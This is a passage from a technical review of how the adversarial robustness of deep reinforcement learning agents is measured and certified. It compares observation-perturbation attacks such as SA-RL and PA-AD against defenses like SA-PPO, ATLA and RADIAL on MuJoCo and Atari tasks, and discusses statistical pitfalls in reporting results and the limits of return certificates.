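However, they ranked the 21 agents by their lowest return under random noise, the critic attack, MAD and Robust Sarsa, then attacked only the median agent with SA-RL. This saved a great deal of computation, since attacking all 21 with SA-RL would have meant training between 2,100 and 4,200 adversaries. But the median agent under the weaker attacks may not be the median under stronger ones.

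Suppose three agents have returns of 3,500, 3,000 and 2,500 under the weaker attacks and 1,000, 2,800 and 2,000 under SA-RL. The second agent ranks in the middle under the weaker attacks, so the paper reports its SA-RL return of 2,800 as the median, although the median under SA-RL is 2,000. In other cases, the reported median could equally be too low. Running SA-RL on a few agents near the middle of the ranking would check for this error with little extra compute.

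Andam and colleagues instead selected agents with high clean returns, discarded those that did poorly against 40 Robust Sarsa adversaries, ran the full search on the rest and reported the agent that performed best under attack. This addresses the fair question of how robust an agent the method can produce, but it also favors agents against which the search happened to go badly. A second, independent search against the selected agent would show how much of its lead remains.

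An agent's measured robustness can also depend on when training stops. Zhang and colleagues ran the Robust Sarsa attack on copies of agents saved at different stages of training. On Hopper, the agent kept a return of 3,181 after 80 percent of its training and 2,244 at the end. On Walker2d, it kept 1,744 after 40 percent, 739 after 60 percent and 3,239 at the end. Returns under attack generally rose with training on most tasks. A developer who used one attack to pick the best copy would need a different attack to measure its robustness fairly.

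### Reporting the lowest return

A tester should run all types of attack, including older ones, and take the lowest return, because it gives the tightest upper bound on the worst-case return. The strongest defense in the 2021 paper combined a recurrent network, training against a learned adversary and a smoothness penalty. Its Walker2d agent had a return of 3,663 under the "optimal" attack but only 3,239 under the older Robust Sarsa attack. Its HalfCheetah agent had returns of 5,058 and 4,806, respectively.

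With 50 episodes per attack, the Walker2d gap is about 2.6 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The HalfCheetah gap is about 1.9 standard errors, so chance is more plausible there. Reporting only the theoretically better attack would have overstated the walker's robustness by more than 400 points.

The newer results show the same pattern. Of the 24 agents that Andam and colleagues attacked with all three methods, Robust Sarsa produced the lowest return for 13, SA-RL for 8 and PA-AD for 3. Many of the gaps were small, but some were large. One walker's return was 3,108 under SA-RL, 2,667 under Robust Sarsa and only 1,603 under PA-AD, which was least often the strongest attack. Their main table therefore includes a column for the worst result across attacks.

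Sun and colleagues instead summarized each defended agent by its average return across attacks. On Ant, SA-PPO's return was 4,986 under random noise, 4,662 under MAD, 3,412 under Robust Sarsa and 2,511 under SA-RL, but −1,296 under PA-AD. An attacker would use PA-AD and make the agent run backwards, yet the average return is 2,855, which suggests that the agent still runs reasonably well.

Adding weak attacks also raises the average return, whereas no added attack can raise the minimum. The 2021 paper gives returns of 4,805 under the critic attack and 4,079 under Snooping for the same agent. Including them would raise the average to 3,308 without any change to the agent.

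The two summaries can rank agents differently. On Walker2d, SA-PPO has a higher average than the 2021 paper's strongest defense (3,259 against 3,178) but a lower minimum (1,042 against 1,224). The difference between the minimums could be due to chance, but a reader who saw only the averages would not know that the order is in doubt.

Averaging over episodes can also hide failures. Andam and colleagues report interquartile means, which exclude the highest and lowest quarter of episodes to make comparisons less sensitive to outliers. But if an attacked agent falls immediately in 20 percent of episodes, earning 0, and earns 5,000 in each of the rest, its mean return is 4,000 and its interquartile mean is 5,000. For a robot, those falls may be the most important result, so a tester should also report the ordinary mean and the share of episodes that end in failure.

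### Running the chosen adversary again

Taking the lowest of many measured returns introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose a tester trains 200 equally strong adversaries, each leaving the victim with an expected return of 3,000, and returns vary between episodes with a standard deviation of 1,000. An average over 50 episodes then has a standard error of 141, and the lowest of the 200 averages will typically be around 2,610 by chance alone. Reporting that average would understate the victim's expected return against each adversary by almost 400 points.

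This is easy to fix. The tester chooses the adversary using one set of episodes, then runs it on new episodes and reports only the new average. If all the adversaries are equally strong, the new average will be close to 3,000. If the chosen one really is stronger, the new average will again be lower.

More episodes also reduce the error. Andam and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes per attack, 50 for each of 20 seeds. With that many episodes and the same spread of returns, the lowest average return among 2,328 equally strong adversaries would be only about 110 points too low. Retesting the selected adversary on new episodes would remove the remaining error and take a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the adversaries.

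### What RoAd-RL standardizes

Different papers implement these choices in their own code, which makes their results hard to compare or reproduce. *RoAd-RL*, the library released in June 2026, provides common interfaces for policies, attacks, defenses and metrics. A user specifies the task, perturbation budgets and random seeds. The library then derives a fixed seed for every episode and saves the results in a standard format.

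The paper's benchmark covers DQN, PPO and SAC agents on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and driving on a highway. It has 192 combinations of agent, attack and defense by the paper's count, including runs without an attack or defense. Each combination runs for 600 episodes, spread over five budgets from 0 to 0.05 and three seeds.

The library offers FGSM, PGD and a saliency attack that changes only the two most influential numbers in the observation at each iteration. It doesn't include a learned adversary, and the paper leaves black-box attacks and certified robustness to future work. Users can add their own attacks, so they could use an SA-RL or PA-AD adversary, but they would have to train it first. The benchmark makes one-step tests easier to repeat, but it doesn't make them a better guide to the worst case.

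The headline metric is the area under the curve of return against budget, divided by the area for the clean agent. It hides a total failure at the largest budget, much as an average across attacks hides the strongest attack. An agent that keeps its full return at every budget up to 0.025 and earns nothing at 0.05 still scores 0.75.

Some of the published scores seem to reflect problems with the test more than robustness. On the landing task, the DQN agent scored 0.79 under FGSM but 0.85 under PGD, although PGD searches the same box with ten steps instead of one. Either PGD searched poorly or its objective is a poor predictor of the return. The PPO agent scored above 1.2 under all three attacks, which the paper attributes to a weak policy that benefits from some noise.

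On the highway task, the PPO agent scored exactly 1.000 under every attack, with and without defenses. Two of those defenses distort observations so much that they cut the SAC agent's score on the same task to about 0.3 and 0.2. The most likely explanation is that the PPO agent's actions barely depended on what it observed. A tester could check this by feeding the agent random observations. If its score still does not change, the agent is robust only because its actions don't depend on its observations.

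## Defenses that looked robust, attacked again

Sun and colleagues also ran PA-AD against agents that earlier papers had presented as robust, including SA-PPO. The table compares PA-AD with the older attacks on the same four tasks. Each attack used the task's usual perturbation budget, and each return is an average over 50 episodes.

| Task | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Share kept under PA-AD |
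|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 | 23% |
| Walker2d | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 | 23% |
| HalfCheetah | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 | 69% |
| Ant | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 | negative |

PA-AD exposed weaknesses in three of these agents that MAD mostly missed. It made the Ant agent run backwards, although that agent earned more under MAD than without an attack. Under PA-AD, the Hopper and Walker2d agents kept less than a quarter of their clean return.

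The tasks differ in which attack exposed the weakness. On Hopper, Robust Sarsa had already removed 70 percent of the return in 2021, and the learned adversaries lowered it only a little further. On Walker2d and Ant, the agents kept 85 and 79 percent of their return under Robust Sarsa, and 65 and 59 percent under SA-RL, then the strongest known attack. Most of the loss on these two tasks appeared only with PA-AD.

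Under SA-RL, the SA-PPO walker earned 1,822 points more than the undefended PPO walker (2,908 against 1,086), but under PA-AD it earned only 238 more (1,042 against 804). A walker gets one point per step for staying upright, so one that stood still for a whole episode would earn about 1,000. The defense still helped on Hopper (856 against 160) and Ant (−1,296 against −2,580), but the improvement on Ant has little practical value because the defended agent still ran backwards, only somewhat more slowly.

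All the returns except those under PA-AD match the 2021 results of Zhang and colleagues to the digit, so Sun and colleagues evidently reused them. PA-AD won with a smaller search than SA-RL, using 50 adversaries per agent rather than 100 to 200.

### HalfCheetah, the exception

The SA-PPO agent on HalfCheetah kept 69 percent of its return under PA-AD. Its returns varied little between episodes, with standard deviations between 16 and 23 in every column, so the result was not due to luck. Under each attack, the agent ran at nearly the same speed in every episode.

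But its clean return of 3,632 was only about half the 7,117 that ordinary PPO earned. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents at each strength of the smoothness penalty and kept the strength whose median agent had the highest return under its worst attack, regardless of clean return. This helps explain how they could select such a slow agent.

For someone who expects attacks, the tradeoff may be worthwhile. The undefended HalfCheetah agent's return fell to −660 under its worst attack, while the slow agent still earned 2,512. However, a stronger penalty does not protect agents equally well in every environment. On Hopper, Zhang and colleagues raised the penalty until the clean return had dropped to 1,436, but SA-PPO's return under attack did not match that of their proposed defense at any penalty strength. Their defense trains the agent against a learned adversary.

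The share of return kept can also mislead when agents differ in speed, so a comparison between defenses should include the returns themselves.

### Training against a learned adversary

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 defense, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), trains an agent and an SA-RL adversary from scratch, in turns. While the adversary stays fixed, PPO updates the agent's policy using experience the agent collects from perturbed observations. Then the agent stays fixed, and PPO updates the adversary to lower the agent's return. In the experiments, each side got one update per turn.

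The agent never sees the true state during this training. Using true states to update its networks gave worse results, because the policy must later act on perturbed observations. Training also took longer on most tasks, with 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO.

The best-performing version adds a recurrent network and a smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's. It was the strongest defense of 2021, and Sun and colleagues later attacked it, calling it simply "ATLA-PPO". It was trained without any proved bounds, because these take a lot of computation for recurrent networks. The penalty instead comes from a two-step gradient search for a bad observation.

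On Ant, most of ATLA's strength came from combining adversarial training with the penalty. Under the worst of six attacks, ATLA had a return of 33 with an ordinary network and 716 with a recurrent one. Adding the penalty to the recurrent version raised its return to 3,765. SA-PPO, which uses the penalty but trains without an adversary, had a return of 2,511.

Sun and colleagues replaced the SA-RL adversary in this procedure with PA-AD and called the result PA-ATLA. The table shows how both defenses performed at the same budgets as before.

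| Task | Defense | No attack | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD | Lowest share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | ATLA | 3,291 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 | 37% |
| Hopper | PA-ATLA | 3,449 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 | 44% |
| Walker2d | ATLA | 3,842 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 | 32% |
| Walker2d | PA-ATLA | 4,178 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 | 54% |
| HalfCheetah | ATLA | 6,157 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 | 42% |
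| HalfCheetah | PA-ATLA | 6,289 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 | 61% |
| Ant | ATLA | 5,359 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 | 4% |
| Ant | PA-ATLA | 5,469 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 | 55% |

Before PA-AD, the ATLA agents kept between 54 and 84 percent of their clean return under the worst attack tried. PA-AD lowered that range to between 4 and 42 percent. On Ant, the return fell from 3,765 under SA-RL to 220, which means the agent barely moved forward over the episode.

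In the ATLA rows, the PA-AD results may come from retrained agents instead of the ones used for the other columns. The appendix by Sun and colleagues describes training robust agents and reporting the median of 21, yet the ATLA returns under the older attacks again match the 2021 paper exactly. Agents trained with the same settings can differ a lot in robustness, but that variation is unlikely to explain drops this large on all four tasks.

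On HalfCheetah, ATLA and SA-PPO earned almost the same return under PA-AD, 2,576 and 2,512. The ATLA agent ran much faster without an attack, so it was the better agent overall, even though SA-PPO kept a larger share of its return under attack.

PA-ATLA agents kept between 44 and 61 percent of their reward under their worst attack. On Hopper, that attack was SA-RL, which the agent had not trained against. SA-RL cut the agent's reward to 1,529, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD, the attack used in training. If Sun and colleagues had tested the agent only with PA-AD, they would have overstated its robustness on Hopper by about 1,000 points.

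### RADIAL and its first tests

On Atari games, the best-known competitor to SA-DQN was RADIAL, short for "robust adversarial loss". Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*, started from an ordinary trained agent and continued its training with an extra penalty computed by interval bound propagation. For a Q-learning agent, let a be the action taken in state s and let y be another action whose estimated value is lower by D(y). The penalty is

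Σ D(y) · max[0, Q⁺(s, y) − Q⁻(s, a) + D(y)/2],

where the sum runs over the other actions. Q⁺ is the highest value that the bounds allow for an action when the observation varies within the budget, and Q⁻ is the lowest. Actions with higher estimated values than a have D(y) = 0 and add nothing.

Suppose the action taken has an estimated value of 10, another action has a value of 6, and the bounds allow each estimate to move by 1.5. Then D is 4 and the bracket contains 7.5 − 8.5 + 2 = 1, so the penalty is 4. If the other action's value is 9.9 instead, the possible ranges overlap almost completely, and the bracket contains 11.4 − 8.5 + 0.05 = 2.95. But D is only 0.1, so the penalty is about 0.3. RADIAL therefore penalizes possible switches to much worse actions more heavily than switches between actions that look almost equally good.

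Oikarinen and colleagues trained their Atari agents with a perturbation budget of 1/255 and tested them with a 30-step PGD attack, averaging over 20 episodes. They also tested at 3/255, a larger budget than any they knew of in earlier work. In an early version of the paper, RADIAL-DQN scored 41,720 on RoadRunner without an attack, 43,920 at 1/255 and 12,480 at 3/255. The corresponding BankHeist scores were about 1,034, 1,038 and 834. The scores at 3/255 are much higher in the final version, at 39,560 on RoadRunner and 1,348 on BankHeist, where the agents lost almost no reward.

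On MuJoCo tasks, the paper tested RADIAL-PPO with MAD and with a "compounding" attack, which learns a model of the physics, predicts where the body will be three steps later, and looks for the perturbation that changes this prediction the most. The compounding attack did about as much damage as MAD. With a budget of 0.075 for both attacks, the walker's return was 4,350 under the compounding attack and 4,475 under MAD. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote that the result increased their confidence in the defense, but that the attack could be improved, for instance by aiming to make the agent fail. The result is weak evidence for the defense because the attack aims only to change the body's predicted position, and a body can end up in a different position without being worse off.

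### The Atari agents under PA-AD

Sun and colleagues attacked the SA-DQN and RADIAL agents that their developers had released. These agents were much harder to attack than ordinary Atari agents, which had collapsed under a single gradient step, so every attack, including the gradient search inside PA-AD, used 30 PGD steps. The agents also played simpler versions of the games than usual. They saw one frame at a time instead of four, and SA-DQN chose among only six actions.

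At 1/255, the budget the agents were trained for, the defenses mostly held. The largest loss was SA-DQN's on RoadRunner, where PA-AD lowered its return by 17 percent, from 46,440 to 38,652. On BankHeist, no attack noticeably lowered SA-DQN's return of 1,237. RADIAL-DQN also lost little on either game, as did RADIAL-A3C, which learns action probabilities instead of action values.

RADIAL's results at 3/255 were mixed. The "preferred action" column shows the attack by Huang and colleagues. The next column shows the same attack with momentum, so each gradient step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The "lowest value" column shows the attack by Pattanaik and colleagues.

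| Agent and game | No attack | Random noise | Preferred action | With momentum | Lowest value | MAD | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIAL-DQN, RoadRunner | 39,102 | 23,766 | 9,808 | 35,598 | 39,866 | 18,994 | 1,366 |
| RADIAL-DQN, BankHeist | 1,060 | 1,011 | 801 | 460 | 842 | 1,023 | 397 |
| RADIAL-A3C, RoadRunner | 30,854 | 30,690 | 30,198 | 29,936 | 29,988 | 31,170 | 29,768 |
| RADIAL-A3C, BankHeist | 847 | 848 | 644 | 822 | 842 | 834 | 620 |

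PA-AD cut RADIAL-DQN's return on RoadRunner by 97 percent. The plain attack on the preferred action, the same kind that Oikarinen and colleagues had used, left a return of 9,808, roughly in line with the 12,480 in the early version of their paper. The clean returns are also closer to that version's, so Sun and colleagues probably attacked the early agents. Their re-test therefore does not show how the improved agents in the final version would have done.

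RADIAL-A3C lost almost nothing on RoadRunner and about a quarter of its return on BankHeist. Its clean return was lower than RADIAL-DQN's on both games, much as SA-PPO's was lower than ordinary PPO's on HalfCheetah. Under PA-AD, however, its return on RoadRunner was over 20 times RADIAL-DQN's.

*Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022) re-tested SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN at 3/255 while presenting a new defense. On BankHeist, both agents scored 1,176 under a 10-step PGD attack, but PA-AD lowered SA-DQN's score from 1,245 to 489 and RADIAL-DQN's from 1,178 to 508. The two PGD results have the same mean and standard deviation, so one may be a copying error. On Pong, both agents scored the maximum 21 points under PGD. Under PA-AD, SA-DQN still won by 18.7 points on average and RADIAL-DQN by 13.2.

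On all four games in the same experiments, PA-AD did less damage to undefended DQN agents than PGD. On BankHeist, for example, PGD reduced the return to 0 and PA-AD only to 102. The PA-AD adversaries were therefore not optimal, at least against the undefended agents, and PA-AD may also have missed weaknesses in the defended agents.

Sun and colleagues also trained agents on the standard four-frame version of BankHeist, using advantage actor-critic (A2C). The table gives the agents' returns under PA-AD, the strongest attack on every agent.

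| Training | No attack | PA-AD at 1/255 | PA-AD at 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary A2C | 1,228 | 436 | 284 |
| Against attacks on the preferred action | 948 | 704 | 521 |
| Against MAD | 743 | 529 | 403 |
| SA-A2C (smoothness penalty) | 1,029 | 836 | 644 |
| PA-ATLA | 1,076 | 862 | 757 |

The description of SA-A2C as "ineffective" under PA-AD is too harsh. SA-A2C kept 81 percent of its return at a budget of 1/255 and 63 percent at 3/255, compared with 36 and 23 percent for the undefended agent. The gap between SA-A2C and PA-ATLA at 1/255 is small enough to be due to chance, so PA-ATLA has a clear advantage only at 3/255.

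### Did the losses come from planning or from a better search?

The usual explanation for these losses is that learned adversaries plan ahead, while MAD and Robust Sarsa do not. *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* gives a related explanation for SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN: both smooth the network but do not account for the consequences of its remaining mistakes.

RADIAL's penalty, for example, allows a swap between two actions with similar estimated values, but those estimates assume that nobody will perturb the agent's later observations. Two routes through a game may be equally good when observations are unperturbed, even though one passes close to a hazard that an adversary can exploit. The penalty would still let an adversary push the agent onto that route. Nobody has measured how much of RADIAL-DQN's loss came from such swaps.

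Planning cannot explain the largest drops on MuJoCo, however, because SA-RL also plans over whole episodes. On Ant, SA-PPO's return was 901 points lower under SA-RL than under Robust Sarsa, and another 3,807 points lower under PA-AD. On Walker2d, the two drops were 900 and 1,866 points. The second drop on each task shows how far the SA-RL adversaries were from the optimum they were trained to reach. A smooth policy probably widens this gap, because random perturbations change the agent's actions even less than usual and the SA-RL adversary gets little reward to learn from.

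The comparison between planning and one-step attacks is closer on RoadRunner, where both used the same number of gradient steps through the same network. The attack on the preferred action left RADIAL-DQN with a score of 9,808, while PA-AD left it with 1,366. The difference came from the goal each attack set for the gradient search. PA-AD's director could have gained its advantage by planning, or simply by learning which actions the search could trigger.

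That second ability may matter a great deal against a defended agent. The attack that pushed RADIAL-DQN toward its lowest-valued action did no damage on RoadRunner, leaving the agent's score at 39,866. RADIAL's penalty is heaviest for actions with much lower values, so the worst action is probably the hardest to trigger. An attack that always aims for it will often fail to change the agent's choice, while a director can target a moderately bad action that works.

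### Did the defenses break the gradients?

A gradient attack can also fail because the network's gradients point in unhelpful directions, which is called gradient masking. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022), which studies image classifiers, describes it as a problem with defenses that exploit weaknesses in some attacks without removing the harmful perturbations. Other attacks often break these defenses, and sometimes a slight change to the original attack is enough. Designers can cause gradient masking unintentionally.

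On RoadRunner at 3/255, random noise lowered RADIAL-DQN's return to 23,766, while the momentum attack lowered it only to 35,598, a warning sign that the attack was weak. The plain attack has the same objective and lowered the return to 9,808, so the momentum attack's search must have done worse. On BankHeist the momentum attack was stronger, lowering the return to 460, compared with 801 for the plain attack. A tester who ran only one of the two would have badly overestimated the agent's robustness on one of the games.

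The MuJoCo results are harder to interpret. Against SA-PPO on Hopper, MAD did not do significantly more damage than random noise. On Ant, the return was 4,662 under MAD with full access to the agent and 4,079 under Snooping, which computes MAD's perturbations on an imitation of the agent. This could mean that the agent's gradients are not useful, since an attack computed on a copy should otherwise not beat the same attack on the original. But MAD maximizes the change in the action, so it may instead have caused a larger but less harmful change. To distinguish these explanations, a tester would have to record both the return and how much each attack changed the action.

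Gradient masking is unlikely to explain SA-PPO's overall losses. If the network's gradients were useless, SA-RL, which does not use them, should have been a stronger attack than PA-AD, which relies on them. But PA-AD was stronger on all four tasks, so the gradients evidently carried enough information for it to do the damage once it had a suitable target.

### Did the agents adapt to one attack?

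An agent trained against one adversary may learn to resist that adversary and few others. The clearest example in the 2021 paper is an agent trained against the critic attack by Pattanaik and colleagues. On Hopper, it scored 2,755 without an attack, 2,681 under the critic attack, and only 291 under SA-RL. Ordinary PPO, with no defense, scored 636 under SA-RL. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained the same way scored 5,440 under the critic attack and 447 under SA-RL.

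SA-PPO did not train against an adversary, so it cannot have adapted to one in this way. The overlap between its penalty and MAD's objective may explain why SA-PPO looked so strong under MAD, but it does not explain why PA-AD did so much more damage than SA-RL.

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that ATLA and PA-ATLA agents may adapt to the adversary they train with, and their results support this. On all four tasks, ATLA, trained with SA-RL, had the higher return under SA-RL, and PA-ATLA had the higher return under PA-AD. ATLA's lead was between 71 and 243 points, which chance could largely explain on any single task, while PA-ATLA's was between 1,024 and 2,766 points.

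If each defense had learned to resist only its own training attack, the gaps would probably be more equal. Neither defense had trained against Robust Sarsa, but PA-ATLA also did better than ATLA under that attack on three of the four tasks, and about equally well on Ant.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues trained both defenses again with at most half as many steps (2 million on three tasks and 5 million on Ant). PA-ATLA now did better than ATLA even under SA-RL, the attack ATLA had trained with throughout, on Ant (2,685 against 2,208) and Walker2d (2,332 against 2,170), though the Walker2d gap could easily be chance. When training time is limited, training against an adversary that quickly becomes strong seems to also help against other attacks.

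## What a certificate rules out and what it leaves open

These losses are all consistent with the proofs. The bounds on SA-PPO limit how far the torques can move at one state. PA-AD's perturbations could not move the torques beyond those limits, yet they reduced the walker's return by 77 percent. It was wrong to infer that an agent that survives a weak attack will survive a strong one, or that small changes in single actions mean a small loss of return. Under some conditions, though, proofs about single actions do establish what the return will be, as the SA-DQN agents show.

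### The SA-DQN agents at a budget of 1/255

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues computed action certification rates for their Atari agents. The table shows the rates for the SA-DQN agents trained with proved bounds, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Game | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Action certification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 1.000 |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 1.000 |
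| BankHeist | 1,235 | 1,232 | 1,235 | 0.984 |
| RoadRunner | 44,638 | 44,732 | 44,678 | 0.475 |

The certification rates show that the evidence for robustness differs greatly among the four agents. The returns alone don't show this difference, because PGD did no measurable damage in any game.

A low certification rate does not show that an agent is fragile. Ordinary DQN agents and SA-DQN agents trained with a gradient search instead of proved bounds both had a rate of 0 in every game, because the computed bounds were too loose to prove anything about either network. Yet on Pong, a PGD attack cut the ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21 and left the gradient-trained SA-DQN agent's score at 21.

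### Why a rate of 1 settles a run

If every action in a Pong episode has a certificate, replaying the episode under attack gives the same return, provided the start and the game's random draws are the same. At the first step, the true state is the same as before. The certificate covers every observation in the box around that state, so the agent takes the same action whichever one the adversary shows. With the same random draw, that action produces the same reward and the same next state. The second step therefore begins in the state that the second certificate covers, and the argument repeats until the episode ends.

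The argument holds however the adversary chooses its perturbations. The adversary may know the network, remember the whole episode and have trained for any length of time. An SA-RL or PA-AD adversary would collect the same reward whatever it did, so it would have nothing to learn from.

The proof applies only if the victim picks its action from the current observation alone, as these agents do, and the adversary stays within 1/255. It also covers only the episodes that the tester checked. Zhang and colleagues point out that Pong starts from a random position and that nobody can check every possible start.

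Fifty certified episodes still provide evidence about the untested ones. If 6 percent of starts led to an episode with an uncertified action, a sample of 50 would include none of them only about 5 percent of the time. A tester can therefore be roughly 95 percent confident that at least 94 percent of episodes are fully certified wins by 21 points. Even if the agent lost every other episode by 21 points, its expected return would be about 18.5, so the tester can certify that return at the same level of statistical confidence.

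Rounding can also hide an unproved step. In an episode of 2,500 steps, a rate of 0.9996 would appear as 1.000 even though one step was unproved. Zhang and colleagues state that the proof covers every frame for Pong, but they give only the rounded rate for Freeway.

### Why a rate of 0.475 settles very little

On RoadRunner, the proof fails at more than half of the steps. Suppose an adversary changes the action at step 40, and the agent enters a state that it did not visit in the measured run. The certificates from step 41 onward cover states on the old path, so they may no longer apply. Nobody measured the certification rate on the new path, so it could be higher or lower than 0.475.

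Proving a return would mean following every path the adversary could cause. With n unproved steps and m possible actions at each, Zhang and colleagues' argument requires mⁿ runs (their appendix prints nᵐ). In a 1,000-step episode with two possible actions at each unproved step, BankHeist's rate of 0.984 leaves 16 such steps, which require 65,536 runs. RoadRunner's rate leaves 525, which require about 10¹⁵⁸ runs. Both counts are rough, since each new path has unproved steps of its own.

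The unchanged return under PGD does little to fill this gap. PGD tries only to make the preferred action less likely, so it may have changed no actions, or only ones that didn't affect the return. RoadRunner scores also vary so much that a loss of up to about 6 percent could easily go undetected in 50 episodes. PA-AD later lowered the RoadRunner return by 17 percent at the same budget, but it caused no loss on BankHeist, where few steps lack a proof.

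### A general bound on the lost return

The theorem that motivates SA-PPO's penalty would avoid the search over paths, because it limits the lost return directly. In its original form, Theorem 5 of the 2020 paper, the loss from any starting state is at most

2 · [1 + γ / (1 − γ)²] · R · d,

where R is the largest possible size of a reward and d is the largest total variation distance, over all states and permitted observations, between the clean and the perturbed action distributions.

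With γ = 0.99, the constant is 19,802. If rewards lie between 0 and R, no policy can have a value above 100·R. The theorem's bound is therefore informative only if d is below 100 / 19,802, or about 0.005.

For a DQN, d is either 0 or 1, because the agent always takes one action with certainty. If an adversary can change the action in even one state, d is 1 and the theorem allows a loss of 19,802·R. The version by Andam and colleagues is less strict because it averages the distance over visited states, but it would still need a certification rate above roughly 99.5 percent, and BankHeist's is 98.4 percent.

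The replay argument gives a better bound from the same information. Run the clean and the attacked agent side by side with shared random draws. As long as they are in the same state, one can match their choices so that they take the same action with probability at least 1 − d. Until their first different action, they collect the same rewards. If the clean agent earns R at every step, the attacked agent's discounted return is then at least

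R · (1 − d) / (1 − γ·(1 − d)).

The table compares the two floors for such an agent, whose clean return is 100·R. The second column expresses d as a shift of one normally distributed torque.

| Distance d | Shift of the torque, in standard deviations | Floor from Theorem 5 | Floor from matched runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 80·R | 91·R |
| 0.005 | 0.0125 | 1·R | 67·R |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | none | 50·R |
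| 0.04 | 0.1 | none | 19·R |

The better bound guarantees only a fifth of the return when the adversary can shift a torque by a tenth of its standard deviation. It assumes that the agent earns nothing after the adversary first changes its action, but in practice a walker usually recovers from a slightly different torque. A useful proof must account for how the environment responds to the changed action.

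### Proving a floor on the return itself

Several methods get this information by running the agent many times with normally distributed noise, of standard deviation σ, added to its observations, so they certify a smoothed policy. One is policy smoothing, from *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021). CROP, by Wu and colleagues, contains several certificates. Li and colleagues certify a measure of the return that also penalizes risk. The table summarizes these methods' return bounds and the attacks the papers compared them with.

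| Method | What the proof bounds | Perturbation budget | Attack | Gap between floor and attack return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Expected return | Straight-line size of the whole episode's perturbations | One-step attack on action values | Large |
| CROP, global bounds | Mean or median return | Straight-line size at each step | 10-step PGD | Large for the mean, much smaller for the median |
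| CROP, tree search | Lowest return from one starting state | Straight-line size at each step | 10-step PGD | None over a wide range of budgets |
| Risk-sensitive bound | Exponential utility of the return | Straight-line or summed size over the whole episode | None | Not measured |

### Policy smoothing

Noise helps because it hides small perturbations. If a sensor reading moves by 0.1 and the agent then adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, most of the values it might see were almost as likely before the attack. The attack therefore cannot greatly change the probability of any outcome. Kumar and colleagues prove that an outcome which the smoothed agent reaches with probability p without an attack still has a probability of at least

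Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

under any adversary with a whole-episode budget of B. Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. An agent that wins 95 percent of its games without an attack wins at least 74 percent if B equals σ, and at least 36 percent if B is twice σ.

The same formula was already known for image classifiers, but the proof for classifiers assumes that the attacker fixes the perturbation before the noise is drawn. In an episode, the adversary can watch how the noise affected earlier steps and react. Kumar and colleagues show that the bound still holds against such an adversary. They first replace any randomizing adversary with a deterministic one at least as strong. They then show that, in the worst possible environment, no strategy beats using the whole perturbation budget on a single number in the first observation.

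To bound an expected return from below, they applied the formula to the probability of exceeding each possible score and added up the results. They estimated these probabilities from 10,000 episodes, and the final floor holds with 95 percent confidence. On CartPole and a one-point version of Pong, the certified floor was higher than an undefended agent's return under their attack, so smoothing is better than no defense at those attack budgets, even against attacks invented later.

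The smoothed agents scored much higher under attack than their floors, and Kumar and colleagues write that they cannot tell whether the certificate is loose or the attack weak. They do call their certificates tight, but in the sense that no better bound can be derived from only how often the unattacked agent reaches each score. Such a bound has to hold even in an environment where one number in the first observation determines the outcome. Pong is not like that, so the agent's worst-case return may be far above the floor.

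The certificates do not scale to long episodes such as full games of Pong, so the paper's main tests end after the first point, usually about 100 steps. If an adversary can make an error of fixed size at every step, the budget needed to cover the whole episode grows with the square root of the episode's length. In the walker tests, an adversary may change 17 numbers by 0.05 at each of 1,000 steps, for a total Euclidean norm of 0.05 × √17,000 ≈ 6.5. Keeping B/σ at 1 would therefore require adding noise with a standard deviation of 6.5 to every observed number, and the walker could hardly walk with that much noise.

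### CROP

CROP's global bounds treat the noise for a whole episode as one long list of numbers. For a budget of ε per step and H steps, the bound on the mean subtracts

(highest possible return − lowest possible return) · √(2/π) · ε·√H / σ

from the smoothed agent's average return. Over 500 steps, this exceeds the full range of returns once ε is about 0.056·σ. Wu and colleagues themselves consider the bound too loose for practical use.

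Wu and colleagues' percentile bound is better because it uses the returns the agent earned. It guarantees that the median return under attack is at least the Φ(−ε·√H/σ) quantile of the unattacked returns. With H = 500 steps and ε = 0.05·σ, this is the 13th percentile. Doubling ε lowers it to about the first percentile. With the 10,000 episodes they sampled, the method gives no lower bound beyond about ε = 0.15·σ, because too few samples fall that low in the distribution.

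Wu and colleagues warn that their derivation of the global bounds does not cover an adversary that adapts during the episode, as both SA-RL and PA-AD do. For the percentile bound, the theorem by Kumar and colleagues does cover adaptive adversaries, and setting B = ε·√H in it gives the same formula.

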